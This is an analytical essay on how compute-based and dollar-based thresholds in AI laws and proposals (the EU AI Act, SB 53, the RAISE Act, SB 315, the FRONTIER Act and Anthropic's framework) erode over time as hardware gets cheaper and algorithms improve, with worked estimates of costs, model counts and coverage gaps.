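Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns from those that score well, raises the question of whether to count the computation used to write them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning takes about six. If a model learns from a quarter of the tokens it writes, it uses eight operations per parameter on writing for every six on learning, so leaving out the writing would omit more than half the total.

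Chip-hours avoid this problem because the chips are occupied either way. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a reinforcement learning stage for MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model, that used 512 H800s for three weeks. That is 258,048 chip-hours, reported at $0.53 million, regardless of how much of the time the model spent writing. The figure covers only that stage, not the pre-training before it.

Synthetic data can change the count by much more. Suppose a company spends 10^26 operations training a large model, has it write a trillion tokens of text, then uses that text to train a small model with 5×10^24 operations. If the large model uses 200 billion parameters per token, writing the text takes another 4×10^23. The small model's total is then 5.4×10^24, about half the EU's threshold, or more than 10^26 if the large model's own training counts. The same question arises for DeepSeek's V3, which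 DeepSeek taught to reason with the help of a model from its R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours of post-training do not include that model's own training.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) also raised the question of synthetic data, but its main finding is a bigger problem for thresholds. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding, but probably used less compute in its final training run. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training so much that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

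Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new methods would match it for $20 million plus $2 million. At $2 an hour in BF16, training compute would fall from about 1.4×10^26 operations to 1.6×10^25, putting the cheaper model below both a 10^26 threshold and a $100 million one. The example shows the size of the saving and doesn't estimate what GPT-5 cost. Even GPT-4.5 doesn't fit its figures, since a note to the same article suggests that model cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost more than twice the example's $200 million.

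If the law also counted experiments, GPT-5 would probably have come out above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including final runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It also expected the drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 to be temporary, with GPT-6 using more than GPT-4.5. But as long as a threshold covers only the final run, developers can move work out of that run and into experiments or data production. The omitted work would have added to both the operation count and the dollar cost, so this affects both kinds of threshold equally.

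### Who can check the figures

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used, for how long, and at what price. It can use the chips' peak speed to calculate the maximum number of operations they could have performed, but not the exact number. Large runs usually achieve 30–50% of that maximum in BF16. When a developer trains in its own data centre, outsiders can't see the hours or the costs.

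A regulator with access to a developer's records can check a FLOP count by comparing the European Commission's two methods, one based on chip-hours and the other on the model's design. If the results differ by much more than recomputation would explain, something is wrong. There is no similar check for the dollar figure. Invoices show what the developer paid, but a market-price rule uses the market price instead, so the regulator and developer could agree on every chip-hour and still disagree about the price.

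*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses the size of DeepSeek-V3 to predict that training took 2.9×10^24 operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours, both within about 12% of the figures that follow from DeepSeek's report. But its predicted cost of $2.9 million is only about half of DeepSeek's, because it assumes a lower price per GPU-hour.

Developers also publish chip-hours more readily than costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* gives 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million H200-hours for the Swiss model Apertus-70B, with no dollar figure for either. Anyone can work out from Apertus's 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens that its training took about 6.3×10^24 operations.

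The most powerful models are harder to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Epoch AI can often estimate compute from the training hardware or the model's design. When it has neither, it may infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. This is reasonable for tracking trends but would work badly for enforcing a threshold, because a model trained with an unusually efficient method would seem to have used more compute than it did, and a regulator would wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

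### How much erosion an error equals

If a developer can justify recording half the true cost, a $100 million threshold works like a $200 million one. The developer can reach twice the effective compute without crossing it. Waiting for better algorithms and cheaper chips would have the same effect after

months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ (ln a + ln p)

For a twofold error in operations, ln *p* drops out. The table uses *p* = 1.49 and also includes the 6.4-fold gap between the two estimates for Gemini Ultra.

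| Yearly factor *a* | Twofold error in cost | 6.4-fold gap in cost | Twofold error in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 months | 15 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 4 months | 10 months | 5 months |
| 16 | 3 months | 7 months | 3 months |

An error of this kind happens once, while erosion continues every year, so over a decade the accounting rules matter much less than the growth of *a*. But they matter a good deal when choosing between a dollar threshold and a FLOP threshold. If a developer can halve its recorded cost by choosing a favourable price, it gains as much on the day the law takes effect as it would from about 21 months of hardware prices falling at the average rate.

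## Who ends up above each line

Accounting choices can move a single developer across a threshold on the day a law takes effect. Cheaper chips move many developers across FLOP thresholds over several years, because the same budget buys more operations each year. A company that spends the same amount on every training run may eventually exceed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP without growing, but it stays on the same side of a dollar threshold.

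### What a fixed budget buys

The cost of reaching a FLOP line falls at the same rate as the price of an operation:

cost after t years = starting cost ÷ p^t

In early 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $10 million, including Clark's allowance for failed runs. If *p* is 1.49, its average, the cost falls by a factor of 2.7 in two and a half years, to about $3.7 million. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk would then reach developers with little more than a third as much money.

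The next table applies the same formula to developers with fixed budgets, starting from $2 per H100-hour in BF16.

| Budget for one run | Crosses 10^25 | Crosses 10^26 | Crosses $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | after 6.6 years | after 12.4 years | never |
| $5 million | after 2.6 years | after 8.4 years | never |
| $10 million | after 0.9 years | after 6.6 years | never |
| $50 million | at once | after 2.6 years | never |
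| $150 million | at once | at once | at once |

A startup with a growing budget can eventually cross the dollar line. If it starts at $5 million and doubles its budget every year, it passes $100 million after 4.3 years. It passes 10^26 operations sooner, after 3.1 years, because chips get cheaper as its spending grows. A rule like SB 1047's, which values compute at market prices, could also put a developer above the dollar line if it owned its chips and trained for much less than a cloud company would charge.

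Chip rental prices in 2026 delayed this effect. At the mid-October price of $2.74 an hour, with Clark's other assumptions unchanged, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, more than in early 2024. On a B200 at the April price, they cost about $8.5 million. Small developers who rented chips were therefore not much closer to the EU's line than two years earlier, although the long-run average suggests they should have been.

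Better algorithms have a less certain effect on who crosses a FLOP line. Heim and Koessler expect both algorithmic efficiency and cheaper hardware to bring more developers with modest resources into scope. Cheaper hardware does so directly, but better algorithms don't make 10^25 operations cheaper. They can bring developers into scope only indirectly, for example by making a run of that size profitable for a company that would not have attempted one before. They can also keep a developer below the line, as they did when DeepSeek trained V3.2-Exp with less than half of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

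A law aimed at dangerous abilities may be right to include some of the small developers above the line. A research group that could not afford to cross the line in 2024 would, when it later did, build a much stronger model than one built at the line in 2024, because methods would have improved.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), study what happens when the cost of training a model to a given performance falls. They include both causes of the fall, cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so their rate is *a* × *p* in the notation used here. They find that the fall lets more developers reach a given performance, which they call the access effect, and at the same time lets each developer reach a higher performance, which they call the performance effect.

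Suppose a leading company spends $300 million on a training run and a smaller one spends $10 million. With *a* at 3 and *p* at 1.49, the smaller company can match the leader's current model after about 27 months. With *a* at 16, it takes about 13 months. But the leader has used the same methods and cheaper chips in the meantime, so if neither budget changes, it still has 30 times as much effective compute. If the leader's budget grows faster, the gap widens.

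Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that the companies that invest most in compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, even though those capabilities spread later. They therefore think it especially important that these companies test their models for new risks and share what they learn. Governments could use the time before a capability spreads to prepare defences, or to restrict the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

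Either kind of threshold can serve the first part of that plan, because the leaders keep spending more and stay above both. The two give different results for the smaller company. After 27 months, its $10 million a run buys about 1.8×10^25 operations, which puts it above the EU's line but still far below 10^26 and even further below $100 million.

Whether a line covers a smaller company that catches up also depends on how the company does it. Suppose a capability needs 1.2×10^26 operations. If a developer reaches it because chips have become cheaper, the training run still uses 1.2×10^26 operations, and a line at 10^26 covers it. If better algorithms have cut the requirement to 4×10^25, the same line doesn't. If the run costs less than $100 million, a $100 million line doesn't cover the developer in either case. So only the FLOP line captures any of the access effect, and it captures only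 the part that comes from hardware.

Hardware accounts for the smaller part of the fall in cost, though. Its share is about 27% when *a* is 3 and about 13% when *a* is 16, measured in logarithms so that the two rates can be added. Most developers who gain access to a dangerous capability will therefore do so partly through better methods, and many of them will stay below a FLOP line too.

The performance effect is less reassuring when the harm depends on an absolute level of ability. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen doesn't become safer because a leading company has a better one.

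### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. The first was GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about two a month followed during 2024. The count relies on estimates for developers who publish little, and may include several models from the same company. At two a month, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028.

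Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect faster growth than that. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, then divided it among runs of different sizes according to the pattern in earlier data. This method can forecast how many models will exceed any threshold, including one that moves with the largest training run.

| Threshold | Forecast |
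|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 models in total by the end of 2028 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 |

The first two rows are 90% intervals and the last gives median forecasts. The number of new models above a fixed line also rises each year. Reaching 200 models above 10^25 FLOP, near the middle of the range, would require about four new models a month from mid-2025, twice the pace of 2024. The yearly count above the moving line grows much less and is within the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues thought a regulator should watch.

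These forecasts don't include a dollar line, but we can estimate its effect. At a *p* of 1.49, $100 million, which bought 7.1×10^25 operations in mid-2024, would buy about 4.3×10^26 by the end of 2028. A new model would then need more than four times as many operations to cross the dollar line as to cross 10^26, so fewer models would cross the dollar line and the regulator would have less to check.

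The counts are rising mainly because of higher spending rather than cheaper chips. *From AGI to ASI* breaks the yearly growth in frontier compute into a factor of 1.5 from hardware and 2.5 from spending, so spending accounts for roughly 70% of the growth, again in logarithms. A dollar line would remove the hardware part of this growth but would still cover more models each year as companies spent more on them.

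### Distance from the frontier

A law meant for the leading companies also needs a line reasonably close to the frontier. If compute at the frontier grows by a factor of *g* a year, the gap above each fixed line grows as follows:

gap above a FLOP line = starting gap × g^t

gap above a dollar line = starting gap × (g ÷ p)^t

Algorithmic progress doesn't change the gap between the leading developers and a developer at either line, because better methods help both equally. Cheaper chips widen the gap for the FLOP line but not for the dollar line, because they also increase the number of operations that $100 million buys. The gap for the dollar line therefore grows only with the leaders' spending.

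Epoch AI has estimated that frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year after 2020. At that rate, with *p* at 1.49, spending would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Over three years, frontier training runs would grow 125-fold relative to a fixed FLOP threshold, but only 38-fold relative to a fixed dollar threshold.

Other evidence points to slower growth. Heim and Koessler put the growth in compute since 2010 at about 4 times a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. The costs of GPT-4 and Grok 4, released 28 months apart, imply growth of 2.9 times a year by the ownership method and 2.2 times by the rental method. Multiplying those two rates by 1.49 gives compute growth of 3.3 to 4.4 times a year.

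A rough figure for late 2026 implies still slower growth. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 2×10^25, so compute would have grown 50-fold in 44 months, or about 2.9 times a year. At 5 times a year, it would have reached about 7×10^27. Because 10^27 is a round number, this is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it suggests that 5 times a year is at the high end.

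| Yearly growth in frontier compute | Yearly growth in spending | Gap above a FLOP line grows tenfold | Gap above a dollar line grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | in 17 months | in 23 months |
| 4 | 2.7 | in 20 months | in 28 months |
| 2.9 | 1.9 | in 26 months | in 41 months |

The dollar threshold stays closer to the frontier for longer than the FLOP threshold at every rate of frontier growth. The difference matters more when the frontier grows slowly, because cheaper hardware then accounts for a larger share of the growth.

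So far the difference has been small. A run of 10^27 operations is 100 times the EU's line and 10 times the line in Executive Order 14110. On H100s at $2.74 an hour, it would cost about $1.9 billion in BF16 or $960 million in FP8, 10 to 19 times a $100 million line. The dollar line was therefore no closer to the frontier in October 2026 than the 10^26 line, largely because rents had risen. If compute then grew by a factor of 2.9 a year and *p* returned to 1.49, a frontier run two years later would be 84 times the 10^26 line and 36 to 73 times the dollar line.

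### The dispute over a federal line at 10^25

The gap between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP became a subject of political argument in the autumn of 2026. In September, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, had already objected to proposals by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slowing frontier AI development. In a post reproduced by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told them to slow down on their own and to stop asking for evaluators to police "competitors who aren't even at the frontier".

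On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft represented the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sacks replied with a post titled "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

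The argument resumed on November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei (2026) argued that the risks of AI depend heavily on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He also set out five principles for legislation, weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Sacks called the proposals regulatory capture, meaning that an established company was using regulation to protect itself from competitors. According to EconoTimes, he reasoned that compliance costs would also fall on smaller firms and independent developers, and that companies with more money could absorb them more easily.

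Anthropic (2026) proposed covering a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, this combined test would cover a small number of developers. Anthropic has long answered accusations of regulatory capture by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in bills it supports, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article that takes Sacks's side.

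It is less certain that this answer applies to the bill. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts attributes the revenue and research tests to the framework and doesn't say that the draft contains them. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in a statement reprinted on the blog thezvi that the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language. The tests therefore probably carried over, but he added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He also listed and responded to four main criticisms of the draft, none of which concerned the 10^25 line.

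Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier. His prediction about startups is harder to support, even for a bill with no revenue test. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, 10^25 operations cost about $19 million in BF16 and just under $10 million in FP8. A well-funded startup can afford that, but many AI startups build products on other companies' models and never train a large one. The top of Kumar and Manning's range is 306 models by the end of 2028, from developers worldwide, some with several models each. That is a large number for a regulator to oversee, but the developers would include far fewer than most Silicon Valley companies.

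The word "eventually" makes his claim easier to defend. If *p* returned to 1.49, the $19 million run would cost about $2.6 million after five years and $1 million after a little over seven. Many more companies might then train models of that size. A bill could also cover startups sooner if it counted the compute used to train a model that they had only fine-tuned. Someone who spent $50,000 adapting an open model trained with 10^26 operations would then exceed the threshold. Anthropic's scope provisions don't specify how to count compute in that case.

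Under the revenue and research test, cheaper chips alone can't bring a startup into scope. The $1 billion research limit would pay for about 52 training runs of 10^25 operations at October's BF16 price. A company that trained one such model a year and earned $20 million from it would be far below both that limit and the $500 million revenue limit. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass the revenue limit after about four and a half years, when it would probably no longer be considered a small company.

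With a revenue floor, the fixed cost of compliance is also smaller relative to the companies that pay it. If the required reports and outside evaluations cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would add about a quarter to the bill for a startup that spends $19 million on its only large training run, but would take only 1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue. A company a hundred times larger would still bear the cost more easily, so Sacks's point about competition remains true, but it applies to mid-sized companies.

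His objection is strongest for those companies. Today a run of 10^25 operations costs about 4% of $500 million, and after five years at the average *p* it would cost about 0.5%. Almost any company with that much AI revenue could then train a model above the line, for example to run its own customer service. It would become a covered developer even though it was thousands of times below the frontier. The FLOP test would exclude very few of these companies, so coverage would depend almost entirely on the revenue test. Annual reviews of the criteria, which Anthropic also proposed, could prevent this, but only if the agency acted on them.

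Anthropic has moved toward a higher revenue threshold and a lower compute threshold. *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million as one example, and the 2026 framework raised it fivefold. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, it considered the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP an acceptable start that might miss some powerful models. The framework's compute threshold is ten times lower. Together, the two changes exempt more small companies and add large ones whose models are further behind the leaders.

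The revenue and research test also leaves a safety gap that Sacks did not raise. A developer with little revenue could spend $100 million on one run in October 2026 and buy about 5.2×10^25 operations in BF16. With *a* at 3, that would match a run of about 5.6×10^26 operations from August 2024, more than any model had officially used by then. The framework would not cover the developer if its research spending stayed below $1 billion a year. This gap hardly exists yet at the frontier, because a run of 10^27 operations costs $960 million even in FP8, and the experiments before it would take the developer past $1 billion. Cheaper chips will open the gap, because at a *p* of 1.49 the same run would cost about $430 million two years later, and a company could train it and still be exempt.

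## Ways to keep a threshold current

Lawmakers could stop a threshold from eroding by lowering it as training gets cheaper, but each cut would extend the rules to developers with less money. Recent US state laws have instead kept the compute figure fixed and added a test of the company's size. Under these laws, a company with little revenue can avoid most of the duties, however capable its model is.

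### Cutting the line every year

To keep marking the same capability, a FLOP threshold has to fall by a factor of *a* each year and a dollar threshold by a factor of *a* × *p*. The table applies these cuts for three years, assuming *a* = 3 and *p* = 1.49 and starting from H100s at $2 an hour in BF16.

| Years | FLOP line | Cost of a run at the FLOP line | Dollar line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | $100 million |
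| 1 | 3.3×10^25 | $31 million | $22 million |
| 2 | 1.1×10^25 | $7.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 3 | 3.7×10^24 | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |

With these cuts, the choice of unit no longer matters to small developers. Each cut to the FLOP line reduces the number of operations in the smallest covered run, and cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation, so the cost of that run falls by a factor of 4.47 a year, the same rate as the dollar line. If *a* is 16 instead, the $100 million line falls to $4.2 million after one year and about $180,000 after two.

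Suppose the duties cost $1 million per model, an invented figure. They would add less than 1% to the cost of a $140 million run, but 14% to a $7 million run and more than 60% to a $1.6 million one.

These developers' models can do what a 10^26 FLOP model could do at the start, so lowering the threshold every year keeps the law from missing them but makes it expensive to obey and enforce. Heim and Koessler see a dilemma, since better algorithms are a reason both to lower the threshold and to raise it.

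Exempting particular groups could reduce that burden. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. This leaves the threshold unchanged for everyone else, but it also means nobody has to examine a dangerous model if a university trains it.

### Revision by a regulator

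Under Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission keeps the 10^25 FLOP threshold in line with the state of the art through delegated acts, which are rules it can adopt without a new law. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still gave 10^25. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives the same figure.

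The wording of Article 51(3) could justify raising or lowering the threshold. It lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend the threshold, which suggests lowering it. If *a* is 3, the threshold would have had to fall to about 1.1×10^24 operations by August 2026 to match what 10^25 operations could achieve two years earlier, when the Act took effect.

But the state of the art has advanced, which suggests raising the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the leading models at any given time, because lawmakers who meant the leading models of 2024 would have specified the date. The largest training runs now take about 10^27 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, about 90 times the threshold that keeps capability constant. The current threshold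 is almost exactly halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. The Commission has to decide which models the threshold is for before it can choose between them, and it can't settle that by measuring technology more carefully.

Heim and Koessler object to the phrase "increased hardware efficiency" in Article 51(3). They also think the article's list of reasons for changing the threshold omits two crucial factors: better knowledge of which models are risky, and changes in how well society can cope with them. If several years of testing showed that models trained with 10^25 operations were harmless, that would be a good reason to raise the threshold even if algorithms had not changed.

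The Act also lets the Commission correct individual misclassifications. Providers can contest their classification, which should become easier for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its criteria include the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a measure that neither cheaper chips nor better algorithms erode. But this measure would do little to identify a dangerous model with few users, and a developer below the compute threshold has no duty to notify the Commission that such a model exists.

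Regulators also have to update thresholds often enough to keep them current. Heim and Koessler wanted the US government to check at least every couple of months whether the thresholds in Executive Order 14110 needed updating. The next table shows how far a FLOP threshold erodes between reviews.

| Time between reviews | *a* = 3 | *a* = 6 | *a* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
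| 1 year | 3-fold | 6-fold | 16-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 36-fold | 256-fold |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require a review only every two years. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise its thresholds but never lower them.

That limit conflicts with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary would have to set each threshold to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, while accounting for advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are mainly a reason to lower a compute threshold. If a model trained with 4×10^25 operations turned out to help people make biological weapons, the Under Secretary could not lower the bill's threshold of 10^26 to cover it.

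An outdated threshold would have greater consequences under the federal bill than under a state law. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model is above the compute line. The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers in this area, so a state could not set a lower line to cover the models the bill misses.

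An earlier version of California's SB 53, the law that followed SB 1047, would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers removed that power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from January 1, 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them.

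This takes longer. Suppose the department recommends a lower line in January 2027, the Legislature passes it that autumn, and it takes effect in January 2028. By then, with *a* at 3, a developer at the new line could reach three times the effective compute the department had in mind. But the Legislature can move the line in either direction or replace it with another kind of test, which is more than the Under Secretary could do. New York and Illinois will also publish yearly reports with recommended updates, starting in 2028 and 2029.

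### Lines that follow the largest model

A law could also tie its threshold to the largest model at any given time. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that equals that model's compute, or a tenth of it, and moves automatically. They would still let regulators adjust it as they learn more about which models are risky.

A threshold set at a fixed fraction of the largest training run prevents over-coverage, because it rises as fast as the frontier. If the largest run takes 10^27 operations and grows 2.9-fold a year, a threshold at one-tenth of it rises from 10^26 to 2.9×10^26 operations in a year. Starting from October 2026 rental prices, with *p* at 1.49, the cost of reaching the threshold in BF16 would rise from about $190 million to about $370 million, so small developers would stay below it.

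Raising the line in step with frontier compute makes under-coverage worse. If frontier compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of *a*, the effective compute a developer can reach without crossing the line grows by *a* × *g*. With *a* at 3 and *g* at 2.9, it grows tenfold in about 13 months, compared with 25 months under a fixed FLOP line. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2×10^26 operations today, twice the current line. A year later it would take only 6.7×10^25, less than a quarter of the new line.

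The rule also needs an accurate figure for the largest run, and several leading companies no longer publish enough information to calculate one. A single unusual project could also distort the threshold. If one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would jump to 10^27, and models within a few times of the previous largest run would immediately fall below it. A legislature could reduce this problem by using the fifth-largest run instead, and by publishing the threshold once a year so that developers know it before they start training.

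When a threshold rises, duties such as protecting the weights should continue for models already in scope, even if the law stops applying to new models of the same size. A model that was dangerous when the threshold was 10^26 FLOP is still dangerous after the threshold rises, and a thief could still want to steal it.

### Capability tests behind a low line

Maldonado wants Congress to have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. In principle this corrects both errors, because the definition would include a small model that can help with an attack and exclude a large one that can't.

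Someone still has to choose which models to test. Under SB 1047's capability-equivalence clause, developers had to predict how their own models would perform. It would be more practical to test models above a low FLOP threshold and base their developers' duties on the results. Heim and Koessler recommend a similar first filter, but this one would be set far below the frontier.

How long this works depends on how far the screening line is below the dangerous level. If the ability takes 10^26 operations today and the state tests every model above 10^24, the compute needed for the ability stays above the line for 4.2 years if *a* is 3, or 20 months if *a* is 16. In October 2026, a run of 10^24 operations cost about $1.9 million in BF16, so the screen would cover some startups. But a startup whose model passed would pay for one test instead of a full set of duties.

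The tests would be as easy to game as before, and the state would have to repeat them after major modifications. In its framework, Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense then, but it sets no date for one.

### From training cost to company size

New York's RAISE Act shows how lawmakers moved away from training costs. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, it had a joint test like SB 1047's. As the law firm A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes, a frontier model had to take more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million in compute. The law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. A company counted as a large developer only if it had also spent more than $100 million on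 compute in aggregate.

The original RAISE Act's $5 million test for distilled models would have covered some models that other laws miss. At $2 an hour in BF16, a distilled model trained with 5×10^24 operations costs about $7 million. The Act would have covered it if its developer had passed $100 million in total, even though the training run was only one-twentieth of the FLOP threshold. But the $5 million threshold erodes like any other dollar threshold. With *p* at 1.49, the same run would cost less than $5 million after about 10 months.

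The aggregate test, by contrast, would gradually cover smaller companies that kept training for a long time, because a running total never falls. A company that spent $20 million a year on relevant training would reach $100 million after five years, even if no single run cost more than $20 million.

PYMNTS reported that IBM and Meta complained the bill would put unworkable burdens on small developers, and that its sponsor, Assemblyman Alex Bores, answered that it applied only to companies spending at least $100 million on training. In March 2026, an amendment replaced that cost test with annual revenue of more than $500 million, the figure California used. Hochul had wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", in words quoted by the National Law Review.

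The same amendment removed New York's test for distilled models. Under the current law, the 5×10^24 FLOP model in the example is not a frontier model, even if one of the world's largest companies trained it. Uniform rules simplify compliance for companies that operate in both states, but here they also increased under-coverage.

Partway through the debate on SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September 2025, lawmakers had raised it to $500 million. The final law applies most of its duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

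Illinois copied both figures. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, goes further than California by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act adds research and development spending to revenue and divides companies into tiers. Anthropic's framework also uses both measures, but a company needs to exceed the threshold for only one.

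| Law or proposal | Compute line | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | 10^26 | More than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
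| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

The FRONTIER Act would require every developer above the compute line to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would have to let a licensed outside organisation assess whether their protections are adequate. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, co-sponsor Scott Franklin defended the spending test as a way to focus on a "handful of companies" and spare startups.

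Joining the two size tests with "and" rather than "or" can change which developers a rule covers. Suppose a laboratory has spent $5 billion in three years on a powerful model and earned only $40 million. Anthropic's framework covers it because of its spending. The FRONTIER Act doesn't count it as a large developer, because its revenue is below $50 million, and neither do the three state laws.

The bill counts development spending whether a company records it as an expense or as an asset. A developer that buys a cluster for training may therefore have to count the purchase price when it pays, not just the value the chips lose during a run. This removes one of the accounting choices that make training costs hard to compare, though a company that uses the same chips for training and for serving customers still has to decide how to divide the cost.

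### How a revenue test ages

Chip prices do not directly affect a company's revenue, so a revenue threshold continues to cover companies of about the same size. A revenue threshold is therefore a better test of which companies can afford to comply than a training-cost threshold of $100 million.

But the exempt companies can train better models each year. Let R be the revenue limit and s the share of its yearly revenue that a company spends on one training run. The effective compute available to a company just below the limit is

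s × R × h × (a × p)^t

where h is again the number of operations a dollar buys at the start. This grows as fast as effective compute at a dollar line on training cost. A revenue test therefore avoids erosion only in the sense that it keeps naming companies of the same size. The capability it leaves out grows by *a* × *p* each year.

A company that earns just under $500 million could spend a fifth of it, $100 million, on a single run. In October 2026 that bought about 5.2×10^25 operations in BF16. Two years later, with *a* at 3 and *p* at 1.49, the same budget would buy about 1.2×10^26 operations, equivalent to 10^27 with the methods of October 2026. The company could match the leading models of two years earlier and still not be a large developer under any of the state laws. A startup with no products might do this sooner, because money from investors lets a company spend more on a run than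 it earns (*s* > 1).

SB 53 would still partly apply to the company, because its run is above 10^26 FLOP. The company would have to report serious incidents and publish a short description of the model, including its release date and intended uses. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk, so the state would not know whether anyone had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

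A test based on the previous calendar year also reacts slowly. If a company started selling its model in January 2027 and earned $2 billion by December, it would not become a large developer in California until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act uses a rolling 36-month period, assessed on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company could pass the $50 million revenue limit within weeks.

Inflation has the opposite effect, bringing somewhat smaller companies into scope. At 3% a year, a fixed $500 million threshold in 2036 would be worth about $370 million in 2026 dollars. The definitions in the state laws don't adjust for inflation, while Anthropic's proposal would adjust its revenue limit.

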